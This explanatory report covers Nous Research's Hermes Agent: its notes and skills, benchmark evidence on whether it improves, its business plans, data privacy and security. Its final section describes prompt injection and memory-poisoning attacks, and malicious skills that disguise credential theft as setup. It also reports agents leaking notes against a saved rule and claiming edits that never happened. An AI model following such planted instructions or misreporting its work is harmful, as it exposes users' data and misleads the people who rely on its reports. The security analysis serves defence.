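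The agent stores what it has "learned" as text, much like a handover document for a new employee. Such a document can explain where the sales files are and why refunds need care, but it will not make the employee better at statistics. A company's staff can read the agent's text, correct it, copy it to a colleague's agent or delete it, which would be hard to do with knowledge stored in a model's weights. However, the agent has to reread the text every time, which uses tokens, and the model can still overlook or misapply an instruction in it.

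### A weekly sales report, run twice

The manager's first request shows what the agent saves. The company, files and token counts in this example are invented, except for the figure of about 3,000 tokens for the list of skills, which is Nous Research's estimate.

On the first Monday, the agent has no skill for the report. It looks through the folders, opens an old file by mistake, finds the right one and posts a table in Slack. The manager replies that the total is too high because the file lists refunds as positive amounts. She adds that she wants figures in thousands of euros in all her reports. The agent corrects the table and saves what it has learned. The whole task takes 12 passes through the model.

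Afterwards, USER.md has one new entry: "Prefers figures in thousands of euros." The session database has the full conversation. The procedure goes into a new skill:

| Part of the skill | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | weekly-sales-report |
| Description | Weekly sales by region, compared with the week before |
| When to use | The user asks for weekly sales or a regional comparison |
| Procedure | Open the two newest files in the "exports" folder; deduct refunds; add up orders by region; calculate the change from the week before |
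| Pitfalls | The "archive" folder has old copies; refunds appear as positive amounts, so adding them inflates the total |
| Verification | The regional figures must add up to the total on the last line of the export, after refunds |

The following Monday, the manager types "/new" and asks for the report again. The system prompt now contains her preference for figures in thousands of euros and one more line in the list of skills. The model matches her request to that line and loads the full skill, which takes 600 tokens. It then writes a script to calculate the table, checks the total and answers, four passes in all. It doesn't need to search last week's conversation.

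| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 15,000 tokens | 15,050 tokens |
| Text of the skill | none | 600 tokens |
| Passes through the model | 12 | 4 |
| Tokens sent to the model, all passes | 246,000 | 64,400 |

The first total assumes that each pass adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, so the model receives 15,000 tokens on the first pass and 26,000 on the last. The four passes in the second run send 15,050, 15,650, 16,650 and 17,050 tokens. The second run uses fewer tokens mostly because it has fewer passes, each of which resends the starting prompt. The difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in tokens, since the supplier discounts much of the repeated text. A background review after either run would add to the cost.

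If the manager had not typed "/new", the second request would have continued the first conversation. The model would then have received last week's messages again, including the mistakes, and started from about 27,000 tokens.

The saved procedure can also cause errors. If the accounting department starts exporting refunds as negative amounts, a script that subtracts refunds from sales will add them instead. The check at the end should catch the error, and the agent could then correct the skill. Without that check, the agent might send the manager a wrong total every Monday.

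## Does Hermes improve with use, and how well do agents do office work?

Nous sells Hermes as an agent that becomes more capable the longer it runs. Suppose the sales manager's reports are better in December than they were in June. The agent's notes and skills may be the reason, but her company has probably also switched to a newer model and installed several new versions of Hermes since then. Each explanation needs a different experiment:

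- To measure the effect of a better model, run the same tasks in the same version of Hermes on the old model and the new one, with no saved notes or skills.
- To measure the effect of a better harness, keep the model and the tasks, again with nothing saved, and change only the harness.
- To measure the effect of notes and skills, let the agent practise, then give it new tasks in fresh sessions, once with everything it saved and once without. The model and the harness have to stay the same.

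Only the last experiment tests Nous's claim. Two research groups have run versions of it on Hermes, and both found an improvement. But they used artificial tasks and short periods of practice, so how much Hermes improves over months at a real company is still unknown.

### The model matters more than the harness

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) compared 12 models and five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, set in workspaces with messy files and conflicting data. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5 percent of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4 percent at about a sixth of the estimated token cost. The harnesses differed much less than the models, ranging from 42.9 percent for Claude Code to 45.2 percent for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's own blog announced the benchmark (Koc, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, 2026), so OpenClaw's narrow first place deserves some suspicion.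 The main result, that the choice of harness hardly matters, is more believable because a company that makes a harness has little reason to want it.

Tests that include Hermes show roughly similar results. *CTBench* (2026), which covers faults in telecom networks, compares Hermes, Codex and Claude Code on the same DeepSeek model. Claude Code was 4.0 percentage points more accurate than Hermes at finding the root cause of a fault, and Codex was 2.4 points less accurate than Hermes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Code's lead over Hermes ran from −2.4 to +11.1 points.

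*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) offers the most favourable comparison for Hermes. It tested Hermes and OpenClaw with the same six models, and Hermes completed more tasks with every model. Its average lead was 2.4 points (about three of the 120 tasks) with one attempt per task, and 5.6 points (about seven tasks) when the agents could revise their work after feedback. With the second attempt, Hermes used 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenClaw and cost 1.7 times as much, so some of its lead may come from doing more work. The second attempt was at the same task, so the result is evidence that Hermes uses feedback well, but not that it improves from one job to the next.

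### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known test of skills, did not include Hermes. It has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, office work and software engineering, each with skills written by people and an automatic test of the result. The skills contained general expertise for that type of task, not the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 percent to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

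For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task. The middle column below is calculated from the differences they published.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

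The agents would have done better without the skills they wrote for themselves. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that some agents never opened their skills, some diverted effort from the task to writing them, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

The reported gain from human-written skills is probably somewhat inflated, because the organisers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. The gain was smaller for office work, at 12.6 points.

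*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models in SkillsBench wrote their own skills after they had been given the task and used them immediately. Hermes normally writes a skill after it has done the work, when it may have a correction to record, such as the sales manager's remark about refunds, which no model could have worked out in advance. The SkillsBench result for self-written skills is therefore decent evidence against asking an agent to write a skill for a job it has never done, but weak evidence against learning from experience.

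Models can also write good skills if a program tests and improves them. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7 percent with automatically optimised skills, 56.4 percent with human-written ones, 45.5 percent with none and 42.9 percent with unoptimised self-written ones. In office work, the unoptimised skills came close to the human-written ones (67.1 against 70.0 percent), but in finance their pass rate was less than half as high (17.8 against 37.8 percent). *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, found that agents using all but one of the models loaded their own skills in nearly every run, but the skills rarely made the answers more accurate. A Hermes skill usually includes a way to check the result of a task, which is useful but does not replace testing the skill on several tasks before relying on it.

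*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that human-written skills raised Hermes's pass rate from 37.2 to 48.0 percent on SkillsBench and from 37 to 70 percent on SkillLearnBench. Neither comparison included skills that Hermes had written itself.

### Hermes with and without what it has learned

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment needed to test Nous's claim. The researchers built 26 series of short tasks, and in most of them an early task gives the agent something worth keeping, such as a preference, a procedure or a corrected date. They then clear the conversation and set a later task that depends on this information without repeating it. Hermes does the later task twice, once with access to what it saved and once without, using the same model, prompt, tools and grading.

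Scores run from 0 to 1. Completing the task counts for 80 percent and recovering from tool errors for 20 percent, while a safety violation brings the score down to zero. Every one of the seven models did better with access, by 0.13 to 0.24 overall. The averages here are calculated from the published figures:

| What the later task required | Gain, lowest to highest model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
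| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Using a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Repeating a procedure with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Looking up stored information at the right moment | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.08 |

The large gains are the least surprising. An agent without memory can't know that a manager wants figures in thousands of euros, so any memory that works would help. "More capable" suggests getting better at the work itself. The third row measures that most closely, and the gain there was only about a third as large as the gain for facts.

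Xue and colleagues also read the records of runs that went badly. In one, Hermes had learned that outside observers must not receive a team's source notes. When a user later asked it to share a note with "the people who should receive it", it sent the note to everyone at the meeting, including an observer, without checking the rule. In another, Hermes solved a support problem but never saved the procedure as a skill, and got stuck on a similar problem later. The researchers added five fixes for such failures, including a check of saved notes before risky actions. With these fixes, the overall gain on one model rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, well within the variation between runs.

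The researchers also tested three other open-source agents with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Overall, nanobot gained as much from its memory as Hermes did, and ZeroClaw gained nearly as much, but Agent-Zero did worse with its memory than without it. Hermes was the only one of the four to gain in all four categories.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found a much larger effect. They mainly studied whether agents pick up harmful habits, so half of the 18 practice tasks in each series were malicious. After practice, the researchers cleared everything except the skill files and set three new, harmless tasks. Over 25 series, Hermes finished 48 of these 75 tasks (64.0 percent) with the skills it had written and 10 (13.3 percent) without any. The notes in memory had been cleared, so they cannot explain the gain.

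Hermes may not improve as much in an office. The new tasks closely resembled the practice tasks, and the experiment used only MiniMax-M2.7, a fairly weak model. Hermes also started from a low base. Without skills, the same model finished 24.0 percent of the tasks in OpenClaw and 60.0 percent in Codex, so some of what Hermes learned may have made up for difficulties that other harnesses did not have. The researchers also had Hermes review its work after every step that used tools, instead of the default of every ten.

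Xue and colleagues tested a version of Hermes from April 2026, with models that have since been replaced, and used a language model for some of the grading. The language model's scores were within 0.25 of the average human score in only 69 percent of a sample. The finding that performance improved is still fairly solid, since all seven models gained and a second group found an improvement with a different design, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Neither group tested what happens after a year, when an agent may have dozens of overlapping skills, some of them out of date.

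### How good is the work?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how well AI models do its own office work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded each task against a list of requirements, using the same standard as for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

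In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a second round in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

A report can meet most of its requirements and still miss the main point, so an average of 82 percent is possible without a single acceptable result. In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An employer would get a draft that someone competent has to check and finish, which may or may not save time.

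The November scores also show that general benchmarks can reveal little about how well a model does a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points between October and November. If the two rounds are comparable, a company that switched its Hermes agent from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 could have seen the agent's work improve greatly within weeks, and might have attributed the improvement to the agent's experience.

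AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to ordinary office work than Epoch's tasks, which come from one small research organisation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, it has 91 tasks from projects that would last several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of emails, Slack threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5, and newer models would probably do better. The scoring behind the 3 percent figure is also strict, since a single missed requirement counts as failure, but a missed requirement in a contract or a tax return can be expensive.

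### What this means for a company that runs Hermes

Hermes would probably have the weaknesses that Epoch found too, because they are failures of judgement and the harness seems to make little difference to how well a model works. Epoch's exact scores do not apply to Hermes, because Epoch tested other tasks with other tools and instructions, and a weekly sales report is far easier to specify and check than a research article. Notes and skills are unlikely to fix the weaknesses, since knowing more about the company does little to help a model recognise which of ten findings matters most.

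One of Epoch's findings suggests a risk in how Hermes learns. If the model behind the background review rates its own output above better human work, it could replace an employee's good procedure with a worse one. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but requiring approval for changes to important skills is an easy precaution.

It also makes sense for employees to write the most important skills themselves and keep them short. Li and colleagues found that compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, compared with 0.7 points for comprehensive documentation. But human-written skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a needlessly complicated method.

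A company can run the third experiment itself. It would set up a second copy of Hermes with the same version and model but no saved notes or skills, give both copies the same recent tasks, and have someone grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. Twenty tasks would be enough to reveal a large effect. But at a success rate of around 60 percent, a difference of two or three tasks out of twenty could easily be chance, so detecting a modest improvement would take a hundred tasks or more.

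## What would a company pay for, and what else could it buy?

A company can already run Hermes Agent without paying Nous, so Hermes for Businesses has to offer what a free program does not, such as hosting, staff accounts and a support contract. As of early December 2026, two months after the funding announcement, Nous does not appear to have released the product, published a price or named a customer.

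### What is on sale and what is planned

In its October announcement, Nous promised a choice of models, privacy and ownership of company knowledge, but gave few details. Its job advertisements are more specific. That month it was hiring someone to lead planning for "managed Hermes Business and customer-controlled Hermes Enterprise". "Managed" normally means that the seller runs the software, so Nous would host Hermes Business, while Hermes Enterprise would run on machines that the customer controls. The new employee would also decide what goes into each version, so Nous had probably not settled that when it announced the round.

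Nous Research was selling installations of Hermes Agent Enterprise, or at least preparing to, almost five months before it announced the funding round. Its *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from May 20, describes an engineer who installs the software for customers, connects it to their internal data and fixes faults. Customers could have it installed in the cloud, on their own premises or across both.

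Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Lives In The Cloud* (2026) offers individuals hosted agents on monthly plans, with one agent per plan and no team plan. Nous Research's *Nous Portal*, an August index of the service, mentions managing teams, credits and usage but lists no page for businesses.

| Feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | On sale, with more than 200 models in Nous Portal |
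| Team accounts and usage records | Partly available in Nous Portal |
| Agent hosted by Nous | On sale to individuals, planned for companies as Hermes Business |
| Agent on the customer's machines | Free without support, planned with support as Hermes Enterprise |
| Installation by Nous's engineers | Nous has been hiring for it since May |
| Skills shared across a company | Nous promises ownership of company knowledge but has not explained how sharing would work |
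| Single sign-on | No announcement |
| Guaranteed uptime | Not in the standard terms |

Single sign-on lets employees use one company account for all their software, so when someone leaves, the employer can end all of that person's access by closing the account. Nous Portal accepts sign-in through some outside services, but that alone doesn't give an employer central control. Nous Research's *Terms of Service* require a customer to notify Nous promptly when a user leaves. Another company, MintMCP, sells single sign-on, permissions and monitoring to companies that run the free version of Hermes.

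The same terms commit Nous to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its services running but set no minimum uptime. Nous may change or discontinue any part of the services without notice, and it promises to answer support requests "as soon as reasonably possible". Such terms are common for cheap online services, but they give little protection to a business that relies on an agent to send invoices. Nous and a customer can agree on different terms, and a business contract presumably would include them.

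As of November 25, Nous Research's blog index listed its fundraising post but no business launch or customer story. The closest thing to a case study is Nous's own use of the agent. Hermes used 1,393 subagents to reorganise its own code in about 19 active hours, cutting its non-test Python code by 34.4 percent. Nous spent about $19,300 on models and estimates that the same job would have cost between $150,000 and $1.8 million by hand.

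By that estimate the agent was between 8 and 93 times cheaper, a range too wide to give a useful figure for the saving. The job also suited an agent unusually well, because automatic tests can check much of a code change and the people at Nous know Hermes better than anyone. The result is reasonable evidence that the agent can handle a large software job under expert supervision, but weaker evidence that it could handle other kinds of work, such as a wholesaler's accounts.

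### Where the data goes

Each time Hermes calls the model, it sends the record of the task so far. If the sales manager asks why a customer has not paid, the model receives her question, the agent's notes about her, its list of skills and the text of every invoice the agent opens. Whether a company's use of Hermes is private therefore depends on where both the harness and the model run.

| Set-up | Who receives prompts and file contents | Location of notes and skills |
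|---|---|---|
| Agent and model on company machines | Nobody outside, unless a tool or chat app sends them out | Company machines |
| Agent on company machines, remote model | The model's supplier, and any reseller in between | Company machines, with copies in the prompts |
| Everything hosted by Nous | Nous, its hosting supplier and usually an outside model supplier | Nous's servers |

**Running both the agent and the model on company machines** is the most private set-up. It requires an open model and a computer that can run it, which is getting easier. *Nvidia lance Nemotron 3.5, des modèles IA ouverts*, an October report by the French technology site KultureGeek, describes a 74-billion-parameter Nvidia model designed to fit in 24 gigabytes of memory, so that it runs on some desktop PCs. That leaves at most 2.6 bits per parameter, compared with 16 in a typical uncompressed model, and compression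 that heavy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. A larger model in the family has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, so it needs a lot of memory but comparatively little computation.

Some firms have little choice about where to run an agent. Petronella Technology Group, which installs Hermes for regulated businesses, says US defence contractors have the clearest case for keeping one in-house, because federal rules restrict which cloud services may hold certain government information.

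Data can still leave the company in this setup. A sales report in Slack passes through Slack's servers, and a web search discloses the search terms to the search provider. A company that uses Nous's paid Tool Gateway, which gives the agent hosted tools, also sends some of its prompt content to Nous.

If a company runs the agent on its own machines but uses a remote model, its files, notes and past conversations stay on its disk, but the agent sends whatever it needs for a task in its prompts. Nous Research supports direct connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which only the chosen provider receives the text. If the company buys access through Nous Portal or OpenRouter, the reseller handles the text too.

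The software agency RapidDev traces this path for US health data in *Is Hermes Agent HIPAA compliant?* (2026). HIPAA, the health-privacy law, requires a clinic to have a signed agreement with any supplier that handles patient records for it. Nobody can sign one for a program that the clinic downloads and runs itself, so the clinic has to check who receives the prompts. RapidDev points out that Nous's documented set-up sends them through Nous Portal.

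A company can send the supplier less data by having the model write scripts that run on the company's own machine. The supplier then receives a short table of totals instead of the individual orders.

**Everything hosted by Nous.** Hermes Cloud, which Nous launched in July 2026, also puts the agent's notes, skills and access to connected accounts on Nous's servers. The French business site JDN tested it in September. Its review, *Prise en main*, praises the quick set-up and notes that customers can choose a data centre in Paris. But JDN found no documented compliance with European data-protection law and concluded that companies could not yet use the service in production with personal data. It also found no assurance in the terms that Nous would not train models on customers' data, and Nous did not reply to its questions before publication.

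Under the current terms, customers own their data but grant Nous a broad licence to use it. By default, Nous may train models on prompts, files and answers, and may supply them to third parties "for any lawful purpose". To prevent this, a customer has to switch on Privacy Mode. Nous then stops storing prompts, uploads and answers or using them for training, with exceptions for security, legal duties and running the service, according to the November 10 version of Nous Research's *Privacy Policy* (2026).

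Privacy Mode may not cover data from before the customer switched it on, and it does not bind outside model suppliers. Nous also continues to collect operational data, such as what it needs for billing. And a hosted agent has to store its notes, so Nous's servers still hold some information about the customer even with Privacy Mode on.

Nous promises not to train general-purpose models on data from Google accounts, or pass that data to anyone who would, whether or not Privacy Mode is on. This promise covers an invoice that the sales manager's agent reads in Gmail through Nous's Google connection, but Nous may train on the same invoice if she uploads it as a file with Privacy Mode off.

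Nous's promise of privacy is thus easiest to believe when a company runs the agent on its own hardware, which is also when it needs Nous least. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run the free agent with an open model, though Hermes Enterprise might make this less work. For Hermes Business, Nous would need to offer better terms than its standard ones to keep the promise. A buyer should want the contract to ban training on its data, because an employee can forget to change a setting.

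### Choosing a model by price

Users of the free program can already switch models with one command and set a preference for low cost, speed or quality. A company might pay for rules set centrally, such as one that sends payroll questions only to a model on its own machines. Nous has not said whether Hermes for Businesses will include such rules.

Cheaper models are often open, since several hosting firms can compete to run the same open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that anyone could buy. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

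A three-month lag hardly matters for a weekly sales report, because models from the summer could already produce one. It can matter a great deal for work that needs judgement, as the rapid rise in Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's office tasks suggests. Raschka's estimate is also based on general benchmarks, so a company should test the models on its own work.

A task costs more than its tokens, because someone has to repair the failures. In an invented example, a cheap model costs $0.20 per report and gets 70 percent right, while a better one costs $1.20 and gets 85 percent right. An employee checks every report and fixes the bad ones.

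- If a repair costs $10 of the employee's time, the cheap model costs 0.20 + 0.30 × 10 = $3.20 per usable report, and the better one 1.20 + 0.15 × 10 = $2.70.
- If a repair costs $2, the cheap model comes to $0.80 and the better one to $1.50.

The two break even when a repair costs the difference in price divided by the difference in failure rate, which here is $1.00 / 0.15, or about $6.67. At $40 an hour, that is ten minutes of work. This assumes the employee notices every error. If some errors reach customers, the better model is worth more than calculated here.

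Prices also change quickly. In November, Nous Research offered Hy4 flash, a Tencent model meant for documents, slides and operating a computer, free for two weeks. A free period is a good time to test a model on real tasks, but a company that builds a routine around the model needs to know what it will cost afterward.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which bothers some buyers. A company that runs Kimi on its own hardware sends no data to China, but it may still dislike the political slant the model acquired in training. Nous retrained an Alibaba model to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts. This is an odd project for a company that calls its own Hermes 4 "neutrally-aligned".

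### Doing it without Nous

Hermes is free, but setting it up and maintaining it takes staff time. Petronella Technology Group (2026) estimates that a basic installation takes 15 minutes and that one fit for production, with monitoring and compliance records, takes several weeks. The firm sells that work, so it benefits from a long estimate. But Clck, an Australian company that runs Hermes on a cloud server for its own team, also warns that someone has to manage updates, logs, passwords, access, backups, monitoring and costs. If this takes four hours a week from an employee who costs $60 an hour, the company would spend about $12,500 a year on labor, not counting tokens.

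A company without a server can rent one. *My colleague Hermes*, a tutorial by the French hosting company OVHcloud, argues that customers can inspect an agent on a rented server, whereas an agent hosted by someone else is a black box. OVHcloud earns money from the servers, and a remote model is just as much of a black box. But OVHcloud also sells access to models, so a European firm could keep both the agent and the model with one European supplier, without involving Nous.

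OpenClaw needs much the same upkeep, and the two agents' small differences in tests are not much of a reason to switch in either direction. For most companies, which agent their staff or contractor already knows should matter more.

The more serious competition for Hermes for Businesses is NemoClaw, Nvidia's platform for running agents under company rules. Nvidia built it on OpenClaw, but it now runs Hermes as well. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for Hermes Agent* (2026), the agent works inside a program called OpenShell, which lets it use only the tools and data the company has approved. If the company has not approved the payroll system, the model can request a payroll file, but OpenShell will not open it. A written instruction to stay out of payroll is weaker, because the model can overlook it.

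NemoClaw is open source and runs on a company's own hardware or in the cloud. Nvidia also describes how a team's corrections could become skills for the whole organisation, under central control, which is close to Nous's promise that companies will own their knowledge. NemoClaw relies on Nvidia's Nemotron and compatible open models, so a company that wants the strongest closed models would have to check whether it can connect them. Its controls can also be used with agents other than Hermes. Klique (2026), which sells software for managing AI in businesses, announced in October that its customers can use OpenShell with Claude Code and Codex.

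Nvidia is an investor in Nous but also gives away part of what Nous wants to sell. This makes sense for Nvidia, which earns its money from hardware. It is a risk for Nous, because a company with good technical staff could combine Hermes and NemoClaw, which are both free, and pay Nous nothing.

Microsoft is in a similar position, since its venture fund M12 invested in Nous and Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant built into its office software. The fund may simply be hedging, and venture funds often back companies that compete with their owners. The new investors together bought only about 6 percent of Nous, so neither Nvidia nor M12 could control the company through this round alone. Still, Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's fund all own part of Nous, which is relevant to customers that choose Hermes to avoid depending on large technology companies.

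### Closed products

The main closed alternatives come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The table compares them with the other options. Its entries for Hermes for Businesses describe what Nous plans to offer.

| Option | Control over data | Cost | Support | Difficulty of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Hermes or OpenClaw | Full, if the model is local | Tokens or hardware, and staff time | Own staff, the community or a contractor | Low |
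| NemoClaw with either agent | Full if the model is local, with enforced rules | Hardware or cloud rental, and staff time | Own staff or a contractor | Low to moderate |
| Hermes for Businesses | Depends on the version and the contract | Not announced | Nous | Probably low |
| Closed business agent | Depends on the contract | Subscription or usage fees | The supplier | Moderate to high |

The best argument for a closed product is that one supplier takes responsibility for all of it. If a Hermes agent fails, the fault could lie with the model's supplier, the hosting firm, Nous or the customer's own settings, and the customer has to find out which. Model quality is a much weaker argument, since Hermes can also use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

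A closed agent can also fit into the systems a company already uses. If the company's email and documents are in Microsoft 365, Copilot follows the existing access rights, so an employee who cannot open the payroll folder cannot see its contents through Copilot either. With Hermes, someone has to set up those limits again. Even Petronella Technology Group, which sells Hermes installations, names Copilot on Microsoft's special cloud for defence contractors as an option that meets the federal rules.

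The contracts also favour closed suppliers. By 2025 all four had promised business customers not to train on their data by default, whereas Nous's standard terms allow training unless the customer opts out. Anthropic and OpenAI already offered single sign-on in their enterprise plans. For now, a small firm with no technical staff would be safer with one of these products and would probably spend less time on it.

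The argument for Hermes is that a company can switch models and keep its skills and notes. The best model for a given job may come from a different supplier in six months, and Anthropic has little reason to make OpenAI's models easy to use. If Nous fails or doubles its prices, the MIT licence lets the company keep using the version of the program it has. A company can also use Hermes with an open model to avoid sending its data to a supplier, which protects the data more reliably than any promise in a contract. This isn't possible with a model that only its developer can run.

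That freedom is greatest for companies that host Hermes themselves. A company that relies on Nous for hosting, tools and connected accounts would have to rebuild some of this elsewhere, although the terms normally give departing customers six months to export their data. Skills may also need revising when a company switches models, because an instruction that works well with one model can work poorly with another.

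The free version of Hermes is already a reasonable choice for a company with technical staff and data that must stay on its premises. To sell to that company, Nous would have to show that its engineers save enough time to justify their fees. Hermes Business could appeal to a company that wants to switch between models but has no one to maintain a server. Nous can compete for that customer once its contract terms match those the closed suppliers already offer.

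## What can go wrong when a company runs Hermes?

A company that runs Hermes on its own machines is also responsible for securing it. The main danger is that the agent reads text from strangers while it holds passwords and can run commands. A malicious email can lead it to send out files or delete them. If the agent saves a bad note or skill, the harm can recur long after the email is deleted. Hermes has many safeguards, and most are on by default. But Nous treats only one of them, isolation by the operating system, as a real barrier against an attacker, and the company running Hermes has to set that one up.

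### Strangers' text and real permissions

The model receives everything as one long text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions from its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent is likely to open.

A sales manager might ask Hermes to summarize the morning's email, including a message that claims to come from a supplier and asks for the customer list. If the agent can only read email, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also open the list and send messages, it may send the attacker the list. An attacker can try this without access to the company's systems by emailing an address whose mail the agent reads.

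A successful attack does more damage if the attacker steals credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An attacker who steals the key to the manager's mailbox can keep reading her mail without the agent until someone cancels the key.

Ordinary mistakes can do similar damage because the agent makes them with the same permissions. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, Hermes sent a team's notes to an outside observer even though there was no attacker. If an employee asks the agent to "tidy up the exports folder", the model has to guess which files still matter. The model may also report an edit that never happened, so Nous Research tells users in *Security*, its main documentation page on the subject, to trust Hermes's own check of file changes over the model's summary. Hermes can take snapshots of files and restore them, which helps with a deleted folder but not with an email sent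 to the wrong customer.

### Attacks that outlast the email

An ordinary prompt injection lasts only until the session ends. But if the model saves the attacker's text as a note, Hermes loads that note at the start of every later session, and the model will often treat it as trusted background information.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,240 test cases in which outside content tries to plant a harmful entry in an agent's memory. It compares Hermes and OpenClaw on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default memory settings. Hermes saved the entry in 66.7 percent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3 percent. Saved entries then influenced a later session 64.7 percent of the time on Hermes and 17.4 percent on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 percent on Hermes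 and 5 percent on OpenClaw.

Dash and colleagues trace the gap to features that also make Hermes useful. Hermes saves notes more readily than OpenClaw and loads them automatically, while OpenClaw's model has to search for them. The study used only one model, and the researchers often pasted the email or web page into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it, so the comparison between the two agents is more informative than the 43 percent figure.

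Other models resist attacks much better. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 36 memory attacks on Hermes and on Nanobot, a smaller open-source agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent later carried out the harmful action, such as sending data to the attacker's address.

| Model | Success on Nanobot | Success on Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.8% | 27.8% |
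| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| GLM-5 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 2.8% |

On Hermes, ten of 36 attacks succeeded with Qwen3 and one with GPT-5.4. Hermes's own memory scanner flagged none of the 89 files that contained attacks, so it doesn't explain the lower rates. The researchers think Hermes's larger set of tools made well-trained models more suspicious. They say Hermes's defences were active, but this seems to conflict with their appendix, which describes a set-up that bypasses Hermes's own memory module. An ordinary installation could therefore do better or worse.

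On Nanobot, planted instructions also worked about as often in the fifth session after they were planted as in the first. Xu and colleagues repeated the same relevant request each time, so planted instructions would probably work less often in a real office, where requests vary.

Warnings help mainly before the model saves a malicious note to memory. On Nanobot, a label marking memory as untrusted cut the success rate of lasting attacks from 16.7 to 3.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 66.7 to 48.5 percent with Qwen3. Most of the improvement came from the agents saving fewer malicious entries. Once an entry was saved, they usually still followed it. In another test, the researchers told the agents they could delete suspicious entries, but none did.

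Automatic detectors also miss many attacks. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best caught 84 percent of attacks with explicit wording but only 43 percent of those that resembled ordinary information. For example, a false statement that staff confirm their passwords on a certain website contains no command, so a detector has little to find.

Cleaning the agent's memory from outside works much better. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Claude Code with a small model, removing the planted material before the later task cut the success rate of lasting attacks from 25.8 percent to 1.8 percent. Hermes's two memory files are short enough for an employee to check in a few minutes. Requiring approval for every change to them is safer still, if somebody reads the requests.

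Zhang and colleagues also ran 328 attack cases, covering memory, skills, tools and shared files, on seven harnesses with the most permissive settings. Attacks on Hermes 0.16.0 with the model Kimi K3 succeeded 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the same model in Kimi Code. This comparison is rough because Kimi Code could not run some of the cases. Their finding that both the model and the harness matter is firmer. In Claude Code, the success rate ranged from 1.3 to 54.3 percent depending on the model. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 16.9 percent of the time in Claude Code but 4.0 percent in Codex. A company that switches to a cheaper model to save on tokens may therefore also lose some protection, and this loss will not show up in the sales reports.

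### Bad skills, from outside and from the agent itself

A skill can do more harm than a note because it gives the agent step-by-step instructions and may include programs. Evidence about malicious skills for Hermes is scarce, so the closest comparison is ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill library. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the security firm Snyk that found ClawHub skills in which stealing credentials or installing malware looked like a routine set-up step.

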